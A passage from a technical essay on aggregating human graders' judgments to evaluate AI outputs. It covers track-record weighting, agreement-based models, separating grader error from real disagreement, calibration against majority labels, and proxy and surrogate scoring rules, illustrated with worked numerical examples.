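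Cooke objects that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts have done equally well, so the pooled probability is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pooled probability of tails falls to 0.32. Leaving out a head has the same effect on the pooled probability of heads. The example is a little unfair, because one toss changes the weights most when the sample is evenly split. Averaged over many samples, leaving one out gives nearly the right answer for any score that adds up item by item. The classical model's calibration score doesn't add up that way, so Cooke may be right about that model.

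Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, criticized the use of seed questions to judge and weight experts. Cooke (2015) replied that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Those data do favour his method, but they come from seed questions, so they can't show whether performance on seed questions carries over to the questions people care about.

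### Weighting by contribution

Two accurate graders who always say the same thing are worth little more than one. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, account for this by removing one person at a time from the pool:

contribution = average of (pool's Brier score without her − pool's Brier score with her)

Each grader's contribution is averaged over the past items she judged. Graders with a negative average get zero weight, and the others get weights proportional to their averages.

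Suppose graders A and B give identical probabilities on ten items. They give the right answer 0.9 on eight items and 0.2 on the other two. Grader C gives the right answer 0.6 on all ten.

| | Brier score alone | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.136 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Grader B | 0.136 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Grader C | 0.160 | 0.015 | 87% |

A is more accurate than C but gets little weight because B supplies the same information. In such a small group, though, the weights go too far. The weighted average scores 0.145 on these ten items, while the plain average scores 0.121, and the best possible weight for C would have been only 38%. Removing A does little harm while B is still there, but the formula cuts the weight of both, and then much of what they know is lost. (With a cutoff at 0.5, the weighted average gets all ten labels right and the plain average gets eight, so even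 here the verdict depends on how the evaluator uses the numbers.)

Budescu and Chen studied a much larger crowd of 1,233 volunteers, who gave probabilities for 104 current events on a forecasting website. They calculated weights for the 420 volunteers who had forecast at least ten events. To forecast each event, they used weights calculated from all the other events.

| Pooling method | Brier score |
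|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.135 |
| All 420 people, equal weights | 0.163 |
| Best past scores only, weighted by score | 0.199 |
| All 420 people, weighted by past score | 0.227 |

On 90 later events, contribution weights beat the plain average 71 times, although they did worse on average for economic events.

Surprisingly, weighting by past score did worse than not weighting at all. One likely reason is that the volunteers chose which events to forecast, so they could score well by choosing easy questions. In one study of ice sheets that Nane and Cooke analysed, differences between questions explained 55% of the variance in where the true values fell within the experts' estimates, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. Evaluators should therefore compare graders on a common set of items where possible, or at least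 compare each grader with others who judged the same items.

### Labelling skin lesions

Weighting by accuracy worked better in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024). On DiagnosUs, 315 people, most of them medical students, sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types, giving labels rather than probabilities. They received feedback on three quarters of the images, and their answers on these gave each person a track record. The other 1,511 images were used for testing, and each received 21 to 25 votes.

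Simple voting labelled 78.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist in earlier research. Eight randomly chosen votes were enough to match the dermatologist.

| Method | Accuracy | Average accuracy across the seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Only the most accurate voter for each image | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| Top seven voters, equal weights | 80.3% | not given |
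| Everyone, weighted by accuracy | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Everyone, weighted by individual error patterns | 79.0% | 78.9% |

Hasan and colleagues say the best combinations of selection and weighting added around 3 to 4 percentage points to accuracy. But their best method that ignored how common each lesion type was beat simple voting by 2.3 points. They also picked these methods from many combinations after seeing the test results, so an evaluator should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

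Selecting people and weighting them are partly substitutes, because the best few voters have similar accuracy, so weighting them adds little. Weighting was the safer choice because including too many people hardly hurt the results. Relying on the single best voter left overall accuracy about the same but did much worse on rare lesions, which matters if the test is meant to find an AI system's rare failures.

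Many labels can also change even when accuracy barely does. Weights based on individual error patterns raised accuracy by only 0.8 points but changed the labels of 6% of the images, or about 90. If these had been labels for AI answers, the changes could have reversed the ranking of two systems even though the labels were about as accurate overall as before.

These methods required different amounts of data per person. Hasan and colleagues estimated individual error patterns only for people with at least 100 past decisions, about half of the participants, and used the group's pattern for everyone else. Budescu and Chen's minimum of ten events seems low for a small panel. If one grader is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the worse grader will have the better record on ten yes/no items 22% of the time, and the two will tie 18% of the time. Each grader needs about 150 items before the expected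 gap between them is twice its standard error. With fewer items, an evaluator should shrink the weights towards equality, as with recalibration curves.

### When agreement stands in for accuracy

Without known outcomes, an evaluator can still see which graders agree with each other. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model for this in 1979, in which the true label of each item is unknown and each grader has her own error rates. The usual procedure starts by assuming that the majority labels are true and estimates each grader's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

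This can recover accuracy without a single outcome. If two graders with accuracies a₁ and a₂ make independent mistakes, the probability that they agree is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). This can be rewritten as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

If the three graders have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, each pair that includes the best grader would agree 66% of the time, and the other pair would agree 58% of the time. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so a₁, the best grader's accuracy, is 0.9. Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the evaluator has to assume that the graders do better than chance.

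The calculation fails when graders share a mistake. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, 30 are obviously wrong and 20 contain a subtle error. Of five graders, three miss every subtle error and two catch them all.

| | Three who miss the errors | Two who catch them |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with the majority label | 100% | 80% |
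| Combined weight, based on true accuracy | 31% | 69% |
| Combined weight, equal votes | 60% | 40% |
| Combined weight, based on agreement | 83% | 17% |

The weights are the log-odds of each percentage, with 100% replaced by 99%. The system's true accuracy is 50%. Grading by the plain share of "correct" votes gives 62%. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from the majority labels and never changes them, so it gives 70% and treats the 20 bad answers as certainly correct. Weighting by agreement makes the score less accurate and removes the only sign that something was wrong.

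Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, use agreement between annotators to recalibrate their confidence. Each annotator chooses a label and states her confidence in it. The researchers divide how often she gives that label when others do by how often she gives it when they don't, then multiply her odds by the result. Suppose there are two possible labels and her confidence is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two rates are 90% and 10%, her odds become 36 to 1, a probability of 0.97. If they are 90% and 30%, her probability becomes 0.92. An annotator who often reports a problem that nobody else does will therefore count for less, whether or not the problem is real.

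Wu and colleagues tested the method by training classifiers on the resulting labels. On tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, with four possible labels, it raised the classifier's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 74.5 to 75.2. On fact-checks of COVID-19 disinformation, with ten possible topics, it lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4. They attribute the drop to too little overlap between annotators. Another possible cause is a step in their formula that lowers a stated confidence of 0.8 to 0.31 when there are ten options, before agreement raises it again.

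They acknowledge that the method is vulnerable when poor annotators agree with each other. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because the test sets consisted mostly of items on which annotators had agreed with high confidence.

Agreement among graders is a good guide to accuracy if the question has one right answer, graders usually find it, they make their mistakes independently, and they judge enough of the same items. Independence is the hardest condition to meet when everyone reads the same AI answer. An evaluator who can check only a few answers against outcomes should include some that split the graders. In the example, checking five of the 20 disputed answers would show that the dissenters were right all five times. If dissenters were right half the time, there would be only a 3% chance of that result.

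### Records on facts and questions of standards

Suppose a grader has an excellent record on drug doses, and the evaluator asks her whether a chatbot's medical advice is cautious enough. Her record shows that she knows the subject and reads carefully, but no outcome could show that her idea of "cautious enough" is better than anyone else's. If the evaluator doubles her weight, the chatbot's score moves towards her standard, but readers may think the score has become more accurate. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, makes a similar complaint about combining experts' judgments for policymakers, who he thinks shouldn't hide behind a "mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements".

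Skill doesn't always carry over even between factual tasks. Among the European economic forecasters Budescu and Chen studied, 41% improved the pooled forecast for inflation or growth but not both. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

Most questions about standards also contain questions of fact. For example, whether medical advice is cautious enough may depend on whether two drugs interact dangerously. A grader who doesn't know about the interaction may approve advice that fails her own standard. Weighting all graders equally would treat her factual mistake as a difference in values.

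That justifies weighting graders by their record for the factual part. An evaluator could first ask the graders for the probability of a dangerous interaction and pool their answers using track-record weights. The graders could then see the pooled probability and vote, with equal weight, on whether the advice is cautious enough. When the two parts are hard to separate, the evaluator could still use factual items to exclude graders who miss obvious errors, then weight the rest equally.

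## Telling error from real disagreement

Suppose ten graders read a chatbot's reply and all give it a 0.5 probability of being harmful. Ten other graders read a different reply, and five say 0.95 while five say 0.05. Both panels average 0.5, whether the evaluator averages probabilities or log-odds. Extremizing, which pushes probabilities away from 0.5, leaves both averages unchanged, as does weighting by track record if all the graders have equally good records.

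If one more grader in the divided panel had said 0.95, making the split six to four, averaging log-odds would give 0.64. Extremizing that by multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 would give 0.81. The result would be the same if all ten graders had said 0.64. Someone who saw only the 0.81 would think the panel was fairly confident that the reply was harmful, even though four of the ten graders in the divided panel were almost sure it wasn't.

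Someone acting on the evaluation may want to treat the two original replies differently, even though both average 0.5. When every grader says 0.5, the graders probably need more information, such as who asked the question. When half say 0.95 and half say 0.05, the evaluator needs to find out why they disagree. A company that blocks replies if at least a third of people find them clearly harmful would block the second reply and keep the first, but it can't apply this rule if it has only the average. Yes/no labels wouldn't help either, because ten unsure graders forced to choose might also split five to five.

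The loss doesn't matter if the user would do the same thing in both cases, such as sending every reply between 0.2 and 0.8 to a specialist. It also matters less when the claim has an outcome and the user only wants a total. If the pooled probabilities are well calibrated, about 500 of 1,000 chemistry answers at 0.5 will be correct, however the graders arrived at 0.5. A split like this is still worth examining, even in chemistry, because five people are almost certain of something false and the other five may be able to explain why it's false.

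Reporting the standard deviation along with the average distinguishes the first panel, where it is 0, from the second, where it is 0.45, but it can't distinguish two camps from a wide scatter. Kamath and colleagues measured spread with differential entropy, which is low when ratings cluster in a few places, even if those places are far apart. For ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.083 and the differential entropy is 0. If half the ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1, the variance rises to 0.203 but the entropy falls to −1.61. High variance with low entropy therefore suggests two camps. The evaluator has to ask the graders more questions to find out why the camps disagree.

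### Asking again and sharing evidence

The simplest way to tell error from real disagreement is to have the same graders rate the same replies again a week or two later. If a grader says 0.95 the first time and 0.4 the second, without having learned anything new, chance probably affected at least one of the numbers. Statisticians formalize this by splitting the variance of scores into parts, as Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* does for tests. For graders, the useful parts are how much they differ in how high they rate replies overall, how much they differ about particular replies, and how much one grader's number changes when she rates the same reply twice. If each grader rates each reply only once, an evaluator can't separate the last two.

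Suppose the average squared difference is 0.10 between two graders' numbers for the same reply and 0.02 between one grader's two numbers for it. Each average is twice a variance, so the variance among graders is 0.05, of which 0.01 is chance error. The other 0.04 comes from stable differences between graders, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If ten graders each rate 20 replies twice, the estimate of chance error will typically be off by about 10%, so the test needs fairly few ratings. Its main weakness is that graders who remember their first answers will repeat them and seem more consistent than they are.

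Automated judges can fail this test too. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that language models often gave inconsistent ratings when asked to judge the same text again.

A consistent grader can still be wrong, like the annotator who twice marked a true claim about vitamin D as false. An evaluator can look for gaps in knowledge by giving all the graders the same evidence. Suppose the reply recommends taking two common medicines together, and the five graders who said 0.95 know of a dangerous interaction between them. The evaluator shows all ten graders a pharmacist's note about it. If the other five move from 0.05 to 0.9, they had disagreed because they didn't know about the interaction, and the original average of 0.5 was too low. If they stay at 0.05, they may have a different idea of what "harmful" means. The evaluator should share the evidence but not the other graders'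 numbers, since some people will move towards the majority to fit in.

Next, the evaluator could change the question, for example by defining a harmful reply as one that could injure a healthy adult who follows it. If the two camps then agree, the original question may have been ambiguous, but the definition may also have required some graders to set aside their own standard. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) cites a distinction by Röttger and colleagues between instructions that invite people to describe their own beliefs and instructions that prescribe one belief for everyone. Agreement under prescriptive instructions shows that people can apply the rule consistently. They may still think it's a bad rule, so the evaluator should ask whether they do.

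| Reason for the split | Same graders, a week later | Everyone sees the same evidence | The evaluator defines "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Many numbers change | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
| Different use of the scale | Split remains | Split remains | Split remains |
| Different evidence | Split remains | Split narrows | Split remains |
| Ambiguous question | Split remains | Split remains | Split narrows |
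| Different standards | Split remains | Split remains | Split narrows, but some graders object to the definition |

Real results will be messier because graders can disagree for several reasons at once. Different use of the scale could easily explain a gap between 0.7 and 0.9, but is unlikely to explain one between 0.05 and 0.95. The evaluator can check for it by comparing how often each grader's 0.7s and 0.9s turn out true on claims with known outcomes.

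### Letting graders mark every reasonable rating

Graders who have to choose one rating may seem to disagree even when many of them would accept either rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, an expanded version of their work on toxicity judges. They contrast forced choice, where a rater picks one option, with a "response set", where she marks every option she considers reasonable.

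Guerdan and colleagues model a forced choice in three steps. Each rater has a stable set of options they consider reasonable, rater error sometimes changes that set, and a rater who still has several options left must pick one. Suppose that of 100 raters, 40 consider only "harmful" reasonable, 30 only "not harmful", and 30 both. If one in ten of the raters with a single view marks the opposite by mistake, the numbers become 39, 31 and 30. If the 30 who accept both options choose at random, about 54 raters say "harmful" and 46 say "not harmful". If those 30 always choose "not harmful", the result is 39 to 61, and the majority label flips although nobody's opinion of the reply has changed. The seven mistakes nearly cancelled out, moving each total by only one, while the switch from choosing at random to always choosing "not harmful" changed 15 labels.

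An evaluator can't reverse this calculation from the labels alone. Even without mistakes, a result of 54 to 46 could come from 54 people who accept only "harmful" and 46 who accept only "not harmful", or from eight who accept only "harmful" and 92 who accept both and split evenly between them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the distribution of response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has a separate option for every possible response set. For a yes/no question, that requires a third option such as "maybe", with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

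The model allows for rater error but doesn't identify which answers are errors. The main experiments assume raters make no errors. An evaluator would still need something like repeated ratings to separate mistakes from stable views.

Those experiments tested how forced choice affects the selection of automated judges. In the final version, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. An evaluator normally picks the model whose labels best match people's forced choices. The model selected this way performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected by comparing response sets. Performance meant either matching people's decisions about which outputs to block or correctly estimating how many outputs had some property.

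The researchers simulated response sets for these tasks instead of collecting them from people. The simulation used a sensitivity parameter β, the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. Suppose 40 of 100 people label a comment "toxic" and β is 0.3. Then 18 of the other 60 would also accept "toxic", for a total of 58. A website that removes comments when at least half of people find "toxic" reasonable should remove this one, but would keep it if it relied on the forced choices.

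The researchers took their range of β values from the language models, whose response sets they could collect. In the August 2025 version, the estimates for rating the fluency of summaries ran from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. This is good evidence that language models resolve such cases differently, but weaker evidence about people. The 31% is therefore best read as how bad the usual method could be if people's β values fall within the same range. The researchers' model also treats people as responding somewhat uniformly, but some may habitually choose "not toxic" whenever they are torn.

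The proposed remedy doesn't need much data. When the researchers had both forced choices and response sets for only 100 items, their method selected judges nearly as good as with complete response sets. With forced choices alone, comparing the full distribution of human and model labels worked almost as well until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. (The measure that did best was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to a label that many people chose.)

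The method covers separate options, not a continuous scale from 0 to 1, but the problem is much the same for probabilities. A grader who says 0.5 may mean that she doesn't know whether the reply is harmful, or that she understands it and considers both verdicts defensible. An evaluator could add two boxes to the form, "I can't tell" and "both answers are reasonable", because a single "maybe" would mix the two meanings.

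### Looking for more than one peak

If graders read a question in two different ways, their ratings may form two peaks. Silverman's test checks for this by drawing a smooth curve over the ratings and increasing the smoothing until the curve has only one peak. Data that need unusually heavy smoothing probably came from a distribution with more than one peak.

Kamath and colleagues ran this test on each of their 210 everyday inferences, which had 25 to 30 ratings apiece from a pool of 328 native English speakers in the UK, the US and Canada. The test never rejected the hypothesis that an inference's ratings had a single peak. Kamath and colleagues take this as evidence that people didn't interpret these items in qualitatively different ways, although researchers had reported such differences for older collections of inferences.

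The result is suggestive, but the test may have been too conservative to detect much. Even if the ratings for all 210 inferences really had a single peak, an exact test at the 5% significance level would reject a single peak for about ten of them by chance, and it would be very unlikely to reject none. Small camps are also hard to detect in samples of this size. If 10% of people hold a minority view, there is a 46% chance that a sample of 28 graders will include at most two of them, and two ratings at the edge of the scale look like stray answers.

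Kamath and colleagues also found no case where people closely agreed that an inference was moderately likely. Ratings were concentrated when the typical rating was very high or very low, and spread out when it was in the middle. Neither of the imaginary panels at the start of this section appeared in the data. A middle-of-the-scale average usually came from one broad hump, with some people at 0.3, some at 0.7 and many in between. An evaluator would mislead readers by reporting such a hump as either "people were unsure" or two camps.

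The width of the hump depends on whether the evaluator rescales people's ratings. Researchers often replace each rating with a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below that person's average. This makes ratings comparable between people who use the scale differently. But a grader who rates three claims 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gets the same z-scores as one who rates them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, although the first considers every claim likely and the second considers one unlikely.

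Kamath and colleagues chose not to convert each person's ratings to z-scores, partly because they took the numbers literally, as likelihoods. They had also tried to prevent misunderstandings of the scale. Participants saw a guide to what its different parts meant, practised on five examples with feedback and had to pass attention checks. Another reason to avoid z-scores is that each person rated a sample of up to 30 inferences. A high personal average could partly mean that she had received more likely ones, and z-scores would remove that difference too.

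These arguments are strong against z-scores, which are computed from a grader's own ratings, but weaker against a recalibration curve, because it compares her ratings with outcomes. If claims that a grader rates 0.95 turn out true every time, the evaluator has evidence that she is too cautious and can correct her numbers. Kamath and colleagues had no outcomes to use, since nobody can look up whether "the" accident on the highway made traffic worse when there was no particular accident. In such a case, leaving the numbers alone seems like the right default.

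Kamath and colleagues had 30 new people rate 30 of the inferences again, and another 30 people rate them with slightly different wording. The average ratings correlated at 0.98 and 0.97 with the original ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the distributions. The averages are clearly reliable, but the spread could still be mostly noise. A new group whose members make random errors of the same size would produce the same spread, so separating chance error from stable disagreement would require asking the same people twice.

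They also found that people took longer on inferences where answers were more spread out, so they argue that the variation reflects difficult items more than noise. The correlation was 0.31, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Difficulty could also cause noise, since a person who finds a question hard may hesitate and then give a number she wouldn't give again tomorrow.

### Comparing groups of graders

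When an evaluator knows something about the graders, a split may match a known difference between them. If the five who said 0.95 are nurses and the five who said 0.05 are not, the split is probably not due to chance. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten graders are nurses, and only two of them match the split perfectly, so a perfect match has a 0.8% chance of happening by luck. An evaluator who tries ten such groupings on 100 evenly split replies would still find about eight perfect matches by luck, so it's better to choose the comparisons in advance.

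Baan and colleagues warn that a single distribution of human answers may not represent any of the groups within it. The average also depends on whom the evaluator recruits. With eight nurses and two others, the same opinions would average 0.77 instead of 0.5, and the system would appear to have become more harmful between evaluations. Reporting each group's average avoids this, but the groups have to be large enough for their averages to be reliable.

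A difference between groups doesn't show whether one group is right. The nurses may know about the drug interaction, or they may be stricter about medical advice because of what they have seen at work. An evaluator has to share the evidence with both groups to find out which explanation is correct.

### Corrections fitted to majority votes

When there are no outcomes, treating the majority vote as the truth and fitting a correction to it can go wrong. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how this happens for machine classifiers in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They made an artificial data set with three clusters of points. All annotators agreed about the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% chose one class and 30% another, so the majority label there was always the same. The researchers trained a small network on the majority labels, then used further majority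 labels to fit three common corrections to its probabilities.

They measured calibration error by sorting predictions into bands of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. They did this once with the majority label as the right answer and once with the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

| Correction | Error against majority labels | Error against random annotators' labels |
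|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three corrections made the network look better calibrated but moved its predictions further from what annotators thought. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a number T. With two options, this is the LLO function with an intercept of zero and a slope of 1/T. The fitted T was 0.62, which gives a slope of 1.61 and would turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.80.

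When annotators disagree, scoring a correction against majority labels can favor overconfidence. If the majority label is always "harmful", a probability of q gets a log score of −ln(q), where lower is better. The score is 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 0.05 for 0.95, and it keeps improving as q approaches 1. If the correction instead has to predict a random annotator's label, and 70% of annotators say "harmful", the expected score is −0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q). That is 0.93 for a probability of 0.95 and 0.61 for 0.7, which is the best possible score. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that temperature scaling with majority labels leaves a classifier too confident, and that the error doesn't shrink as annotators disagree more.

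The problem also appeared with real annotators. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with many human labels each, fitting to majority labels gave a T of 2.03, while fitting to the full distributions of labels gave 3.18. Both reduce the classifier's confidence. With two options, the first would turn 0.99 into 0.91, and the second would turn it into 0.81. When Tao and colleagues fitted a more flexible correction to majority labels, it consistently did worse than temperature scaling when measured against the annotators' distribution.

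A flexible correction fitted to the full distributions reduced this error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, across four data sets. (Two of the four, both of skin lesions, used annotator labels generated from a model of how doctors confuse diagnoses.) Evaluators may find it more useful that temperature scaling worked as well with one randomly chosen annotation per item as with the whole distribution. A single label can't show that an item is disputed, but if annotators split 70/30 on many similar items, about 70% of the single labels will fall on the majority side, which is enough to fit the temperature.

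A human grader's recalibration curve can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 70% of people would call each of 100 replies harmful, and a grader gives each one 0.7 because she correctly anticipates this split. A curve fitted to the majority labels, which are all "harmful", raises her 0.7 to nearly 1. Her adjusted grades would seem perfectly calibrated against more majority labels, but they would no longer reflect the 30% who disagree. If the evaluator instead fits the curve to one random person's label for each reply, it leaves her 0.7 roughly unchanged.

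Whether that is an improvement depends on why the other 30% disagree. Tao and colleagues treat disagreement as a real feature of the task, not as annotators' mistakes. But if 30% of people mark a correct chemistry answer as wrong because they don't know the reaction, the majority label is the better target. A curve fitted to randomly chosen people's labels would then lower an expert's justified 0.95 to about 0.7. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the disagreement is real or due to error before choosing which labels to fit.

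*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* makes a similar argument about training. It attributes models' poor calibration on subjective tasks to the usual practice of training them on average ratings or on ratings reduced to yes or no. Training on the full distribution of ratings brought models closer to human judgments and reduced the need for later corrections.

### How much disagreement is information?

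*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes a long-running dispute between researchers who try to resolve variation, by taking majority votes or dropping contested items, and those who want to keep it. Plank wants to keep it, and prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that at most one view can be right. In Plank's view, people usually give their best judgment, and their answers differ because a text is ambiguous, they are uncertain or hold different opinions, or several answers are correct.

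The opposing view is that most differences come from inattention, misunderstanding or lack of skill, so an evaluator should average them out. This is clearly true for some tasks. In the blood-cell experiments, every image had a known answer, so whenever two novices gave opposite labels, one of them was wrong. Some of the apparent benefit of keeping disagreement also comes from fixing mistakes. In Pavlovic and colleagues' study of ambiguous digits, correcting the labels improved accuracy more than keeping the spread of answers did, at least for images people agreed on.

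But if the noise view is right, differences between graders should mostly vanish when they are careful and consistent, and sometimes they don't. The mental-health rater with a stricter idea of good boundaries, for example, was consistent but still differed from the others. Plank also cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their items. That is too much to dismiss, though most items could still have one right answer.

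Each side tends to use examples that suit its view. People who study medical images or trivia have outcomes to check judgments against, and in such tasks disagreement usually means that someone is mistaken. People who study toxicity or the meaning of sentences often have no such outcomes, so they can't show that a minority is wrong even when it is. I therefore expect neither view to hold for AI evaluation in general. Disagreement is mostly error when graders check arithmetic, mostly real when they judge tone, and a mix of both when they assess medical advice.

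Even supporters of keeping variation accept that some of it is error. Plank calls separating errors from signal an important and largely overlooked challenge, and Baan and colleagues note that it's hard even to define an error when several answers are plausible. Repeated ratings help only with chance error, because a shared misconception would persist across them just as a considered moral view would.

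Running every test on every reply in a large evaluation would cost too much. An evaluator could instead have the same graders re-rate perhaps 50 replies with the widest spread and 50 chosen at random, then share evidence about the replies they still disagree on. The random sample matters because a reply can have a wide spread by chance, so the most divided replies will usually look somewhat less divided the second time, even if the stable differences are real.

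Plank's most practical recommendation is to publish each person's labels, even for only a small part of the data, along with background information about the people where this can be done responsibly. Treating noise as disagreement makes a score look less certain than it should, and treating disagreement as noise hides a minority view. Other researchers can correct either mistake later if they have the individual ratings, but not if they have only a pooled 0.5, because very different panels can produce that number.

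## Using a human probability as the answer key

Some evaluators use a pooled human probability as the answer key and score an AI system by how far its own probability is from it. This lets them score systems even before anyone knows whether the claim is true, but it can rank the wrong system first.

### When the worse forecast wins

Suppose a claim has a true chance t, meaning that a share t of claims with the same evidence turn out true. The graders' pooled probability is c. Two systems state probabilities x and y, and m is the midpoint between them. Against outcomes, the first system's expected Brier score is (x − t)² + t(1 − t). The second term is the same for both systems, so the one closer to t wins. Against the graders' probability, the one closer to c wins. The first system's score minus the second's is:

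against outcomes: 2(x − y)(m − t)

against the graders: 2(x − y)(m − c)

Scoring two systems against the graders' probability c instead of the true chance t reverses their ranking exactly when the midpoint m of their forecasts lies between c and t. For example, suppose the true chance is 0.9, the graders say 0.75, and the systems forecast 0.75 and 0.9. The midpoint is 0.825, which lies between 0.75 and 0.9, so the ranking reverses.

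| | Forecast of 0.75 | Forecast of 0.9 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score, true chance 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Expected Brier score, true chance 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Squared distance from a key of 0.75 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.75 |
| Squared distance from a key of 0.9 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.9 |

Doubling the log-odds of 0.75 gives exactly 0.9, so extremizing the key by a factor of 2 corrects the ranking. But if the true chance is 0.75, the graders were already right, and the same step makes the overconfident system win. Because the graders' number is the same in both cases, the evaluator needs outcomes for similar claims to tell them apart, or a good reason to think that the graders each had different evidence, which would make their average too cautious.

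Adding more claims doesn't always help. Averaged over many claims, the gap between the two systems is:

gap against the graders = gap against outcomes − 2 × average of (x − y)(c − t)

The last term is close to zero if the graders' errors are unrelated to how the systems differ. But cautious graders give probabilities that are too low for likely claims and too high for unlikely ones, and a cautious system's probabilities differ from a bold system's in the same way. The graders' errors then favour the cautious system on every claim, so scoring more claims makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

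### Proxy scoring rules

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) propose a way to score forecasts on questions such as whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030 without waiting until 2030. They score each forecast by its squared distance from a stand-in for the outcome, which they call a proxy. They prove that stating the true chance gets the best expected score if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true chance. The proxy can be too high on some claims and too low on others, as long as the errors cancel out for each level of true chance.

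The outcome is itself an unbiased but noisy proxy for the true chance. If the true chance is 0.9, the outcome is 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9. But when the claim turns out false, a forecast of 0.75 scores better than a forecast of 0.9. An evaluator needs 64 such claims before the expected gap between the two forecasts' scores is twice its standard error, while a proxy of exactly 0.9 ranks them correctly on the first claim. A slightly biased proxy can therefore do as well as real outcomes when there are few questions. As the number of questions grows, the noise in the outcomes averages out but the proxy's bias remains.

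Witkowski and colleagues built their proxy by doubling the log-odds of the average forecast, the same step that turned 0.75 into 0.9. The factor of 2 had worked best in earlier seasons of the geopolitical tournament that supplied their data. On 98 questions with 426 forecasters, scores based on the proxy predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores based on outcomes did. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy will be slightly biased in practice. The bias could be much larger for someone evaluating chemistry answers, who has no earlier seasons of data for choosing the factor.

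The midpoint condition is specific to the Brier score, the only proper scoring rule whose expected penalty depends just on the distance from the true chance. Under the log score, the dividing point between 0.75 and 0.9 is 0.834 instead of the midpoint, 0.825. The choice of rule can matter even with a perfect key. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true chance is 0.7, and a forecast of 0.79 beats one of 0.6 on the Brier score but loses on the log score.

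### Surrogate scoring rules

Surrogate scoring rules accept a biased stand-in and correct the score for its errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with the simple case in which the evaluator knows the error rates. Suppose the stand-in is a true/false label that marks a share e₁ of true claims as false and a share e₀ of false claims as true. A forecast's Brier score would be B₁ if the claim were true and B₀ if it were false. The surrogate score is:

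label "true": [(1 − e₀)B₁ − e₁B₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁)

label "false": [(1 − e₁)B₀ − e₀B₁]/(1 − e₀ − e₁)

For example, a forecast of 0.9 has B₁ = 0.01 and B₀ = 0.81. If the label has e₁ = 0.1 and e₀ = 0.3, the surrogate score is −0.12 when the label is "true" and 1.21 when it is "false". If the claim is true, the label is "true" 90% of the time, and the average surrogate score is 0.01. If the claim is false, the label is "true" 30% of the time, and the average is 0.81. Both averages match the real Brier score. The formula that corrects a system's accuracy for a judge's two error rates uses the same idea, and both methods give noisier results as e₀ + e₁ gets closer to 1.

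Usually nobody knows the error rates. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, estimate them from the forecasts alone. To score one person's forecast on a claim, they draw a random label based on the average of everyone else's forecasts. If that average is 0.75, the label has a 75% chance of being "true". They then use the pattern of forecasts across many claims to estimate how often such labels are wrong. The evaluator also has to know whether true or false claims are more common, because people would agree just as often if all their forecasts were reversed.

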